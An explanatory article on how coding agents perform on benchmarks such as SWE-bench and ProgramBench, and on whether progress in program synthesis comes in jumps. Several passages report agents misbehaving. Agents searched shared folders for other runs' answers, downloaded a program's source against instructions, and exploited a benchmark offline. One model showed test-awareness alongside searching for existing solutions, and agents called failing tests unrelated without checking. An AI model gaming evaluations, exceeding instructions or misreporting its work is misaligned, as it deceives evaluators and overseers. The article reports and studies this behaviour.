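Agents were better at finding the right file than the right lines in a comparison on 848 tasks from 203 projects, reported in The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*. Simple keyword search barely beat chance. The words in a bug report such as "RuntimeWarning on Overflow" appeared far more often in a project's templates and documentation than in its source code. Agents did clearly better than keyword search because they search step by step.

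An agent that has found the right code can still make the wrong change. CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026) describes experiments on Kubernetes, a system of several million lines of code that runs software across many computers. Agents that had found the right files often failed to connect changes across them, or wrote a fix that looked sensible in one place but was wrong for the system as a whole. The author had expected success to depend mainly on finding the right code. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites its team's earlier work, in which six language models repaired fewer bugs when the necessary edits were further apart in the codebase or less alike.

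### What SWE-bench scores mean

The best-known test of coding agents is SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023. It uses real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub. The agent receives a report or request with a copy of the project from before the change, and edits the code. Hidden tests then check the result. Some failed on the old code and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass.

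When SWE-bench appeared, the best model resolved 1.96% of its tasks. According to Wang and colleagues, agents now resolve more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because human reviewers excluded tasks with vague descriptions or unusable tests from Verified.

In February 2026 OpenAI audited the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the findings in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

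These two faults push scores in opposite directions. The flawed tests affect at least 82 of the 500 problems, so an agent that fixed every bug correctly but couldn't guess what those tests required might score only about 84%. Memorised solutions raise scores by an unknown amount. In *SWE-QA-Pro*, Cai, Lyu and colleagues make a similar complaint about tests of how well models understand whole projects, since models can answer questions about popular projects from memory. A gap of a few points between two leading models on Verified is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

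The rise from 2% to over 70% is probably mostly real, because agents also do fairly well on a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) lists Pro scores of 64.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5, both models from spring 2026. But the paper also warns that Pro, like the five other benchmarks it used to build its own, contains some tests that require details the task description never mentions.

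### Why agents cope with large tasks

SWE-bench tasks differ in many ways, so a failure doesn't show what the agent found hard. Balepur and colleagues at Microsoft Research therefore generated 6,840 tasks in which they could vary one difficulty at a time. Each program is a network of small functions that call one another and do random calculations. The tasks are standard code cleanup, such as deleting unused functions, or adding an input to one function and passing it down through all the functions below.

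The researchers increased the size of the tasks from 5 to 200 in four ways:

- the number of functions to edit
- the number of irrelevant functions in the program
- the number of steps in a calculation that determines which code runs
- the number of separate instructions to follow

An answer counted only if every function gave the right output on 50 random inputs and the edit followed the task's other rules.

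Eight models without tools got worse as the tasks grew in any of these ways. Six agents running in GitHub's Copilot stayed close to perfect at almost every size, but on instruction-following tasks, all of them except Claude Opus 4.7 did worse at size 200. Tools made more difference than the choice of model. On the other three kinds of task, at sizes above 100, the small GPT-5.4 Mini with tools beat the much stronger GPT-5.5 without them.

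The agents did this by writing small programs. They used text search to find functions by name. To pass an input through many functions, they wrote a script that parsed the code and moved the variables. They ran long calculations when they needed the results. A script that edits five functions can usually edit 200, so the larger tasks were barely harder. A long list of different instructions in English is harder to turn into a script.

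The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models without tools, which had to reprint the entire program, including the functions they weren't changing. With 200 functions, that tests accurate copying as well as understanding. Asking for only the changed lines didn't solve the problem, since most of the models tested that way did worse.

Balepur and colleagues also classified the agents' actions. About 36% were edits, and another 36% were reading or analysing code. As the tasks grew, agents generally put more effort into reading and analysis, but their editing effort grew only with the number of instructions.

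To see whether this applied to real software, the researchers examined records of six models working on SWE-bench Verified. Agents that read and analysed more were slightly more likely to fail (correlation with success −0.200), as were agents that edited more lines (−0.159). Both correlations are weak, so reading and analysis account for only about 4% of the variation in success and lines edited for about 2.5%.

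The paper treats this as evidence that understanding is a bigger obstacle than editing, but the gap is small and the direction of cause is unclear, since being stuck also leads an agent to read more code. When the researchers controlled for differences between models, the total amount of text an agent generated predicted failure better than either measure, which suggests that agents do more of everything on hard problems.

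### Merging two classes

The stronger evidence comes from a task that Balepur and colleagues designed to need a lot of understanding and little editing. The agent gets two classes that do nearly the same calculation in different ways. It must move everything they share into a third class, called the parent, and leave only the differences behind. A tiny version might look like this:

```
# First class            # Second class
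p = 3 * a                u = b + a + a + a
q = p + b                w = u + c
r = q - c
```

Both classes compute 3a + b, then one subtracts c and the other adds it. The correct answer puts 3a + b in the parent and leaves one line in each original class. To find it, the agent has to recognise that the first two lines on the left do the same thing as the first line on the right, although the names, the order and the number of lines differ.

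The two classes had 5 to 200 lines each and differed in one line. Accuracy falls as the classes get longer, but how soon depends on the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 still solved nearly every task at 50 lines, so the researchers had to use 200-line classes to study its mistakes. Most of the models without tools got no more than half the tasks right at any size.

Accuracy rose more when the researchers stopped renaming variables than when they removed any other disguise, which suggests that the agents were matching names as well as comparing logic. Accuracy fell when the classes differed in three or five lines instead of one.

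These failures were milder than the paper's title, *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, suggests. In more than 90% of cases the merged program still behaved correctly. The agents usually failed because they left too much duplicated code in the original classes, which makes a project harder to maintain but doesn't break it. Accuracy was much higher when the researchers told the agents that only one line differed, so they could often find the difference if they knew how small it was. Otherwise they tended to stop at a merge that worked.

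Some agents had looked for other runs' answers in shared folders, which could have inflated the scores. The researchers repeated part of the experiment in sealed environments and got the same pattern of results.

### Building on their own code

SWE-bench resets the project to working code before each task. In practice, an agent that maintains a project inherits whatever it did last week. Jin and colleagues measured the effect of this with 100 chains of related bugs, mostly three bugs long, from 54 Python projects. In one condition, the agent started each bug from code in which people had correctly fixed the earlier ones. In the other, it started from its own earlier fixes. These are the percentages of bugs that GPT-5.5 fixed:

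| Position in the chain | Starting from correct code | Starting from its own code |
|---|---|---|
| First bug | 61.2 | 62.5 |
| Second bug | 70.4 | 40.5 |
| Third bug | 75.9 | 28.2 |

Across seven models, the average success rate fell from 58.9% to 36.5%. The later bugs were, if anything, easier, so the agent's own code must have caused the decline. Letting the agent keep its earlier conversation barely helped on average, though it helped GPT-5.5.

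Jin and colleagues looked at later bugs that agents failed to fix when working from their own code. In 48% of these cases, the same agent succeeded when it started from correct code. When the researchers could trace a failure to a particular file, the agent had usually changed too little earlier on. In one project, the original developers changed five files to fix a bug, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. The agent then made the right edit for a later bug, but the fix failed its test. Some of these omissions aren't the agent's fault, since the first report may not have indicated that the other files needed work.

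The agent fixed every bug in almost as many chains when it built on its own code (17%) as when it built on correct code (20%). An agent's code therefore seems reasonable to build on when it is correct. The damage comes mainly from bugs that the agent failed to fix and then built on.

FeatureArc, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues at Tencent published in October 2026, supports the same conclusion with newer models. Its 73 tasks follow the history of real features. In one, the agent first adds a command that starts a job, then one that also waits for the job to finish, and then support for files. The agent can write and run its own tests, but it is not told whether a stage passed the hidden tests.

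The ten agents passed 62.7% of first stages but got the whole feature right only 28.5% of the time. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%, and GPT-6 Astra fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. Much of this fall comes from having to pass several stages in a row. An agent that had got everything right so far passed the next stage about 70% of the time. This rate didn't fall at later stages, so agents that have made no mistakes don't seem to get worse as a feature grows. The average feature has 3.6 stages, and starting at 62.7% and multiplying by 0.7 for each further stage gives about 25%.

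Agents passed the tests for new behaviour in 70.2% of stages that followed a success, but in only 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Harder projects don't explain the gap, which was almost as large between agents working on the same stage of the same task. In 94.9% of the stages after a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed in only 50 stages and fixed the problem in 34 of them. Three language models made these judgements, and a researcher who checked 60 of them without seeing the models' answers agreed on 56.

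Agents broke the project's existing behaviour much less often, in only 3.3% of the runs where the new feature worked at the end.

### Breaking what already works

*SWE-Chain* (2026) found more damage of this kind when agents upgraded whole packages from one release to the next. Its 155 upgrades form 12 chains, and at each step the agent starts from its own version of the previous release. In spring 2026, nine combinations of model and agent software passed an average of 44.8% of the tests for new behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 60.8%, but it still broke roughly one previously passing test for every four new ones it passed. The average agent broke about one for every two. These results were measured after the agents had a chance to repair errors that had stopped the tests from running properly.

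The same paper shows how much agents rely on people to spell out what must not change. The researchers varied the instructions for one chain of upgrades to pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. With only a description of each problem, Opus 4.7 passed 62.6% of the new tests but broke about 12 working tests for each new test it passed. When the instructions also set out the expected behaviour and the constraints, it passed 66.1% and broke about one working test for every seven new tests it passed. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern. The size of the effect may be peculiar to pytest, since a single bad change to a testing tool can make thousands of its tests fail at once.

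The agents could have found some of the unlisted requirements. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which an agent's own tests covered every listed requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 46 of them, the task's specifications stated or implied what the agent had missed. In the other 14, it followed from the project's existing code.

### Working code that is hard to maintain

A program can pass its tests and still be unpleasant to change. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* measures this on 36 problems with 196 checkpoints. For each problem, an agent writes a program and then extends it as new requirements arrive. The agent sees a description and some examples, but not the tests, and chooses the program's structure itself.

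One of its measures, erosion, shows how far a program's complexity is concentrated in tangled functions. A function's complexity is roughly the number of decisions it contains, plus one. Each function gets a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, and 20 functions with a complexity of 2 and four lines each. The large function weighs 12 × √100 = 120, and the small ones weigh 2 × √4 = 4 each, or 80 together. Erosion is 120/200, or 0.6. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns.

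The table shows five of the 34 runs on the leaderboard. A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program also passed all the earlier ones.

| Run | Checkpoints solved (%) | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium effort | 15.3 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, high effort | 9.7 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
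| GPT-5.4, high effort | 9.2 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The best score is only 16.3%, partly because missing one detail at an early checkpoint rules out passing any later one. If only the core tests at each checkpoint count, the Opus run scores 74%. Tidier code didn't reliably mean better results. GPT-5.4 had the lowest erosion but solved few checkpoints. Erosion also varied between runs, with three runs of GPT-5.4 at the same listed settings measuring 0.28, 0.39 and 0.51.

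A project's maintainers, who decide whether to accept a change and have to live with the result, are best placed to judge it. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, reports a rough substitute for their judgement. Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 62.1% of tasks with a single attempt. When a solution also had to avoid bloated code and follow the project's practices, the figure fell to 34.7%. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 34.7% on this stricter measure. Each of the three models solved 33 tasks, but only 13 tasks were common to all three.

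By this standard, more than two-fifths of Opus 5's working solutions weren't good enough. But two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged the quality. Ehrenberg says that their scores align with those of expert human annotators, but those experts may not know a project's history as well as its maintainers do. Maintainers might reject a tidy change for reasons that aren't in the code, or accept an ugly one because it fixes something urgent.

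### Do tools replace understanding?

The near-perfect scores on large tasks have two plausible explanations. One is that tools replace understanding. An agent can find every call to a function by text search and edit them all with a script without knowing what the function does. Its success would then be due more to the tools than to the model.

Knowing which tool to use can also be read as a form of understanding. An agent that uses a script to pass a new input through 200 functions has to know what a function call is, which functions the change affects and what a correct result would look like. The programmers Koenemann and Robertson studied also searched for the parts they needed instead of reading everything, and few people would conclude that they didn't understand code. If understanding means being able to predict what a program will do, an agent that reliably predicts this by running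 something has a useful kind of understanding, at least for code that can run.

The second reading fits the evidence better, because agents with the same tools differ in how well they use them, and they still fail when a suitable tool is available but not obvious. A script could find much of the shared logic in the merging task, although Balepur and colleagues describe the task as hard to script. Every line is a sum or product of whole numbers, so the script could run both classes on the same random inputs and pair the variables whose values agree, whatever their names. Earlier synthesizers used a similar method to merge programs that gave the same outputs. Lines that come after a difference would need more care, but an agent that understood how the problem worked could handle many of those too.

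This reading also sets a higher standard, because it requires an agent to know when its work needs checking and what would count as a check. Wang and colleagues found that 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Of these, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. An agent that misreads a requirement tends to write a test with the same misreading, so running the test doesn't reveal the mistake.

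Agents also made poor use of failing tests. In 367 stages, the agent finished with one of its own tests failing, and in 321 of those it said that the failure was unrelated or had already existed. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but it did so in only 23 cases.

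## Can AI systems build whole programs without a programmer?

An agent that seldom checks its own work may do little harm while a programmer reviews each change. Autonomous programming removes that programmer, so the agent has to do every part of the work itself. For the shopkeeper's page where customers book repairs, the parts are:

| Part of the work | Example from the booking page |
|---|---|
| Deciding what is wanted | Who gets the slot if two customers choose it at the same moment? |
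| Designing | Which part of the program stores the bookings, and which parts may change them? |
| Writing | The code that shows free slots and saves a booking |
| Checking | Sending two bookings at once to see whether the page refuses one |
| Maintaining | Changing the code when the payment company alters its service |

Programming contests mostly test writing code, while SWE-bench and the chains of related tasks test changes to software that other people designed. Unlike these tests, a benchmark from May 2026 requires an agent to design a large program from scratch, using a finished program as the model to imitate.

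### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a program's executable, the form that a computer runs directly, and its user documentation, but not the source code that people had written. The agents had to write their own source code, in any language and with any structure, and a script that turns it into a working executable.

The 200 programs come from public GitHub projects. They include the text-search tool ripgrep, the database SQLite, the interpreter for the PHP programming language, and the audio and video converter FFmpeg. The median program has 8,635 lines of code and the largest has 2.7 million. These are mature projects, with a median age of almost eight years and a median of 22 contributors.

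An agent finds out what a program should do by running it. If the executable were `larger`, an agent could enter 3 and 5, see 5, then try negative numbers, equal numbers and text. The documentation might not cover the text values "10" and "9", but running the executable would show the result. The agents could run each executable but not read its contents, so they couldn't convert it back into source code. They also had no internet access.

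Other agents, which could see the original source code, had written hidden tests by running each program on many inputs and recording the results. There are 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. One test for the compression tool zstd compresses random data, changes a single byte of the result, and checks that the program detects the damage. The early tests were often too weak, and a trivially wrong program passed 18.5% of them on average. Automatic checks on test quality cut this to 3.7%, and the researchers then deleted the tests that such a program could still pass. The tests don't measure speed or memory use.

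A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test. None of the nine models solved any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on six tasks (3%). The models generally did best on small command-line tools, and none came close on FFmpeg or the PHP interpreter.

### Stopping before the program was right

Each agent had six hours and 1,000 steps per task, but in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs it submitted its program before reaching either limit. With GPT-5.4, the agent called the model an average of 16 times per task, at a cost of 33 cents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it averaged 475 calls and $27. More calls didn't guarantee a better program, since Opus 4.7 averaged 93 calls and did better than Sonnet.

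Agents that stopped early hadn't checked their work well enough, since the original executable was available for comparison the whole time. An agent could have generated thousands of inputs, run both programs on each and looked for differences, much as o3 compared a fast program with a slow one in contests. The agents did run or inspect the original often, in 23% of Opus 4.7's turns and 34% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but this evidently wasn't enough. John Yang, the benchmark's lead author, says in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026) that it tests curiosity as well as coding, because even a skilled engineer can't reproduce behaviour they never looked for.

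The agents' programs were also designed differently from the human-written originals. Yang and colleagues compared the two for runs that passed at least 75% of the tests. The agents' programs had a median of 1,173 lines in three files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. The agents wrote far fewer functions, and these were usually longer. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all its code in one step and, in about 40% of its runs, never changed a file after creating it.

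The agents' programs are shorter partly because the agents most often chose Python, which usually takes fewer lines than the languages of the originals. A program that fails a quarter of its tests may also be short because it lacks features. The small number of files is harder to justify in software that somebody will have to maintain, but the task did not reward agents for making their code easy to change. Yang says that even a model that solved 80% of the tasks would leave something to be desired if it put everything in single Python files.

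### Were the tasks impossible?

Some critics argued that the benchmark was impossible because an agent can discover only the behaviour it thinks to look for, whereas the agents that wrote the tests could read the source code. For example, a program might behave normally unless someone types one secret word. Anyone who typed the word would see the hidden behaviour, but no reasonable amount of experimenting would find the word.

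Something like this may have happened with seqtk, a tool for processing DNA sequences. One critic found that its tests use two commands missing from the agent's documentation, one that finds runs of a repeated letter and another that counts short sequences. Yang and colleagues had audited all 200 tasks and reported no test that relied on an undocumented command, so if the critic is right, the audit missed at least one program. The researchers also argue that every task is solvable because an agent can observe any tested behaviour by running the executable. The same is true of the secret word, so this argument doesn't show that an agent could realistically find the behaviour.

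Critics also noticed that the original programs fail some of the generated tests, including about a tenth of those for one task. But the benchmark ignores the tests that the originals fail, so they can't lower an agent's score.

Hidden commands could prevent full solutions, but they don't explain well why near solutions are rare. On a task with 770 tests, a program can fail 38 and still pass 95%. Unless obscure behaviour accounts for more than 5% of the tests on most tasks, the agents must also have got a good deal of discoverable behaviour wrong.

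The rule that every test must pass makes progress look more abrupt than it is. Suppose a program has an independent 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests. It will pass all of them about once in 2,300 attempts. At 99.9% per test, it will do so 46% of the time. Real tests aren't independent, since one missing feature can fail dozens of them, but small improvements can still raise a score from zero to a respectable level.

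ProgramBench's *Can language models rebuild programs from scratch?* (2026) defends the strict rule. Every task includes easy tests, such as whether the program prints its help text, so an average pass rate would overstate the quality of a program that did little else. One failed test can also reveal a serious fault. Both points are fair, but under this rule a small fault in a rarely used option counts as much as a fault that makes a database lose data. Some critics proposed weighting the tests by importance, or checking whether other software that depends on the original still works with the copy.

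Nobody has measured how well people would do on these tasks. Yang and colleagues estimate that an average task could take a person or a team days, weeks or months. One developer attempted similar rebuilds for MirrorCode, a smaller benchmark from Epoch AI, and couldn't recall getting a perfect score, despite using software that searched automatically for odd cases. An exact copy has to include the original program's bugs, so the developer sometimes had to spoil a clean design to reproduce a wrong answer.

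MirrorCode selected programs that a person could feasibly rebuild, and it reports that AI can solve most of them. Opus 4.6 apparently failed on the hardest, an implementation of the configuration language Pkl, with a budget of about $550. The zeros on ProgramBench in May therefore reflected strict scoring and some unfair tests as well as real weakness, and they were not good evidence that agents couldn't build a useful program from scratch.

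### Later scores and memorised code

The scores began to rise within a week. ProgramBench listed these results on 11 May 2026:

| Model and setting | Passed every test (% of tasks) | Passed at least 95% of tests (% of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.5, no effort level listed | 0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra-high effort | 0 | 4.5 |
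| Claude Opus 4.7, no effort level listed | 0 | 3.0 |

The only full solution was for cmatrix, a program that fills a terminal with falling characters and is among the easiest tasks. GPT-5.5 went from three near solutions to 27 when the settings allowed it to do more work, so the low scores in the original study were partly due to the settings.

An unofficial copy of the leaderboard from October 2026 shows Claude Opus 5.5 passing at least 95% of the tests on 141 programs, or 70.5% of the tasks. This figure needs to be checked against the official leaderboard. If it is right, the best result rose from six near solutions to 141 in five months. The number of full solutions could be much lower. Yang had guessed in the Snorkel AI interview that a model would reach 80% in a year to a year and a half.

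Memorised source code could explain part of such a rise, because every program in the benchmark is public. ProgramBench says that the models had certainly seen the projects in training. In May it offered reassurance partly because the scores showed that whatever the models remembered was not enough to solve the tasks. That argument no longer works once a model nearly solves most of them.

Yang and colleagues also made the agents write in a different language from the original program's, which should have lowered their scores if they were reciting remembered code. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did drop noticeably, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2% and the rest barely changed. The result is evidence against word-for-word copying as the main explanation, at least for the GPT models. It doesn't rule out memory, because a model that remembers how a program works can translate it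 into another language. The result also doesn't apply to newer models, for which the experiment would have to be repeated.

Several facts suggest that memorization doesn't fully explain the improvement. Most of these projects had been public for years, so earlier models had presumably been trained on them too and still failed. GPT-5.5 improved with extra effort, without any new training, and its solution to cmatrix was entirely in Python, unlike the original. Practice at this kind of task is a likelier source of improvement. Yang and colleagues point out that their method for turning GitHub projects into tests could also produce training material. A model trained that way would have learned a real skill, though perhaps one that works best on well-known command-line tools.

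Agents with internet access can also cheat by looking up the source code. In early trials, Claude Opus 4.5 worked out which project an executable came from and downloaded the source. Yang and colleagues then gave four models internet access, told them not to look for the source, and had nine language-model judges read each run. A majority of the judges found cheating in 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini.

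The judges often disagreed. In one case they split five to four over whether an agent could read the code of other libraries that the program used and that were on the same computer. Yang and colleagues concluded that they could not police this reliably and blocked internet access. But a company that lets an agent work alone would have the same problem, and could face a copyright claim if the agent copied code against instructions.

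Snorkel AI (2026) reports that ProgramBench's team later described agents exploiting the benchmark even without internet access. In Snorkel's tests on 50 tasks from another benchmark, Claude Fable 5 showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in 49.0% of trials, compared with 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. These signs tended to appear alongside a search for an existing solution.

Fable 5 refuses some requests or passes them to the less capable Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, shows that this fallback affected 100% of Fable 5's ProgramBench tasks, so a leaderboard score listed under Fable 5's name may largely reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

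### A compiler and a port

Agents have also completed large individual projects in which people gave them more help with checking their work. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 Claude agents working in parallel had written a compiler for the language C. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long and could compile Linux, the core of a widely used operating system.

These agents could see which tests failed, whereas ProgramBench hides its tests. They could also use GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. When the new compiler's build of Linux didn't work, a script compiled most of the files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If that build also failed, the fault had to involve the files the new compiler had handled. This let many agents look for different bugs at once instead of all getting stuck on the same one.

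Carlini left the compiler's code to the agents and put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment, so he had done much of the checking in advance. The compiler still needed GCC for a small piece of code that starts Linux on some processors. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off, and towards the end of the project new features often broke old ones. The result was remarkable for agents that wrote all the code, but few programs have requirements as settled as those of a C compiler, which has a published standard and decades of accumulated tests.

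A port, which rewrites a program in another language, has an even closer oracle because the old version already does what the new one should. Agents ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust in 11 days under the supervision of one engineer. The port came to 535,496 lines, or almost 50,000 a day, so the engineer can't have read most of it closely. Checks against the old program's behaviour had to replace that review. The size and speed of the port don't show how often the engineer had to rescue the work, so it is better evidence that one person can now direct a very large rewrite than that agents can do one alone.

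### When nothing can say what is right

Yang and colleagues compare running the executable to asking a product manager, the person who decides what a piece of software should do. The executable is ideal in this role because running it gives an immediate, consistent and definite answer to every question. But a shopkeeper who wants a booking page may never have thought about what should happen when two customers choose the same slot, and may change their mind after seeing the result.

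An agent building a shop's booking page could give the slot to the first customer who pays, when the shopkeeper wanted to offer regular customers priority. Another shop's booking page would show one possible rule, but not whether it suits this shop. More effort would help an agent much less here than on ProgramBench, because experimenting with the program can't reveal the shopkeeper's preference.

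Coding benchmarks provide little evidence about how an agent would handle a customer who has left something important unsaid, because their designers treat an unclear request as a defect. In an OpenAI audit of roughly 730 coding tasks, human reviewers considered 34.1% of them broken. One common fault was a description that left out requirements which the hidden tests enforced and nobody could reasonably have inferred. Removing these tasks makes a benchmark fairer, but the remaining ones barely test how an agent deals with missing requirements. The broken tasks don't measure this well either, since a benchmark seldom lets the agent ask a question.

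The problem is milder when the missing requirement is a project convention. Newer models still score much lower on the stricter measure in Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, with Claude Opus 5.5 falling from 61.8% to 39.3% and GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 36.8%. An agent can infer many such conventions by reading the existing code, which it can't do when writing a new program.

Most commercial work falls somewhere between copying an executable and guessing what a shopkeeper wants. A firm that replaces its payroll system can compare the new payslips with last year's, so an agent has an oracle for most of the calculations. But somebody has to read the law to work out how to apply a tax rule that starts in April, because last year's payslips don't cover it. And if the old system has been overpaying for night shifts, an exact copy will overpay too, and the firm must decide whether to keep the mistake,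 correct it quietly or tell its staff.

An AI agent may still be able to build a program without a programmer when the requirements are unclear, because the customer can clarify them. If the agent can build a booking page in an hour, it can show the page to a shopkeeper and revise it the same morning based on the shopkeeper's feedback. This works well for problems the shopkeeper can see, such as a missing phone number. A clash between two simultaneous bookings won't appear in a short demonstration, so the agent has to anticipate it and ask the shopkeeper how to handle it.

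## Has progress in program synthesis come in jumps?

The few long records of program synthesis results contain one modest jump, when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, followed by faster progress. A jump here means a gain far larger than the earlier trend would give in the same time. Most tests in the field's history had no earlier trend for comparison. On ProgramBench, for example, the best result rose from six nearly rebuilt programs to 141 in five months, if the unofficial leaderboard is right, but the test was new in May 2026, so it is unclear whether that gain was a jump.

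### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress arrive at once. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Five years ago some measure stood at 600, and it had been rising by 2 a year. Now an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 is worth 100 years at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the invention is 95 years early. In general:

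jump in years = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

The method needs at least two earlier points to calculate a rate. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and any jump over 100 years large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier record was regular enough that the new point clearly departs from it.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applied this method to 38 trends, including bridge spans, ship sizes and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found robust large jumps in 12 of the trends (32%), all from ten events. Nuclear weapons, for instance, delivered about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. AI Impacts chose trends it suspected contained jumps, so jumps are probably less common in technology in general.

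Two of the trends concern AI, and neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that AlexNet, a neural network, won in 2012, though the contest had only two years of earlier results.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers draw through the earlier points. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if past ship sizes are fitted with an exponential curve. On a hyperbolic curve, which bends upwards more sharply, it was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

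### Capability, scores, use and attention

A jump on one measure may not appear on another. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per unit of weight than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they made explosives more cost-effective. Of the 39 large jumps in the survey, robust or not, 32 were in features of products, such as the height of a building. Six other trends came closer to measuring what a product was for, and none had a large jump.

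In program synthesis, a score is a result on a particular test, while a capability is what a system can do across the tasks the test is meant to represent. Practical use can change even when scores and capabilities don't. Microsoft researchers published FlashFill in 2011, but its potential audience jumped when the company put it into Excel 2013. Public attention is even less closely tied to scores and capabilities. ChatGPT made language models famous in November 2022, although OpenAI had been selling access to closely related models for months.

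Revenue, a rough measure of use, has grown faster each year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth would have sped up even if neither company's growth rate had changed.

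### What the older record can show

AI Impacts' method requires repeated measurements of the same thing, which most of the history of program synthesis lacks:

| Development | Main measure | Earlier results on that measure |
|---|---|---|
| Programs from proofs, from 1969 | Examples that each system's builders chose | None |
| FlashFill, 2011 | Spreadsheet edits learned from examples | None |
| Codex, 2021 | HumanEval | None before the test's own paper |
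| Coding agents, from 2023 | SWE-bench | None before 2023 |
| Reasoning models, from 2024 | METR's time horizons and the Epoch index | Several years |

The result from proof-based synthesis that looks most like a jump is the running time of the KIDS transport scheduler, which took minutes where one older program took about 36 hours. However, this compares only two programs from roughly the same date. Without a record of how fast schedulers had been improving, nobody can tell how many years of progress at the usual rate the gain represents.

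FlashFill is also hard to compare with earlier systems. Summers's 1977 system learned from examples too, but it rearranged lists and did not handle spreadsheet text, so the two have no score in common. The annual SyGuS contest did produce scores that can be compared over time. Between 2014 and 2017, its solvers went from solving none of one set of bit-manipulation problems to solving all of them. But there are no comparable scores from before the contest began, and it covers only one style of synthesis.

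The size of Codex's jump is difficult to measure because HumanEval was too hard to register whatever progress came before it. With one attempt per problem, GPT-3 solved none of the benchmark's problems and Codex solved 28.8%. Testing older models would extend the series backwards, but most would presumably also score zero. The earlier rate of progress would then be zero, and dividing by it would make any gain worth infinitely many years.

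SWE-bench appeared at the same time as the agents it measures, and the first score on it was 1.96%. Scores later rose quickly to over 70%, but there is no slower period on the same test to compare that rise with. The evidence that these developments were not a jump is therefore as weak as the evidence that they were.

### Why steady improvement can look sudden

Suppose an agent must get all 100 steps of a task right, and it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability p¹⁰⁰. The last column below gives the number of steps at which the agent's chance of success falls to one half.

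| Reliability per step | Success on 100 steps | Steps for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

A researcher who tested agents only on the 100-step task would see them almost always fail at 95% accuracy per step and succeed on the great majority of attempts at 99.9%. Someone who measured errors per step would see a steady decline. The last column also rises steadily, since halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage.

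The calculation fails when agents correct their mistakes. Suppose an agent goes wrong on 5% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors. Only 0.5% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the chance of success over 100 steps is about 61% instead of 0.6%. Errors also aren't independent. In the FeatureArc tests of coding agents, an early mistake made later failures much more likely, and the agents seldom noticed the early mistake.

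ProgramBench's main score has the same property as the 100-step task, because a rebuilt program must pass every test. Yang and colleagues found that no model fully solved any task, but that result doesn't show whether a program failed half the tests or only two. An average pass rate would show the difference. In the earlier example of 770 tests, the average pass rate would have risen by less than a percentage point while the chance of passing every test went from almost nothing to nearly half.

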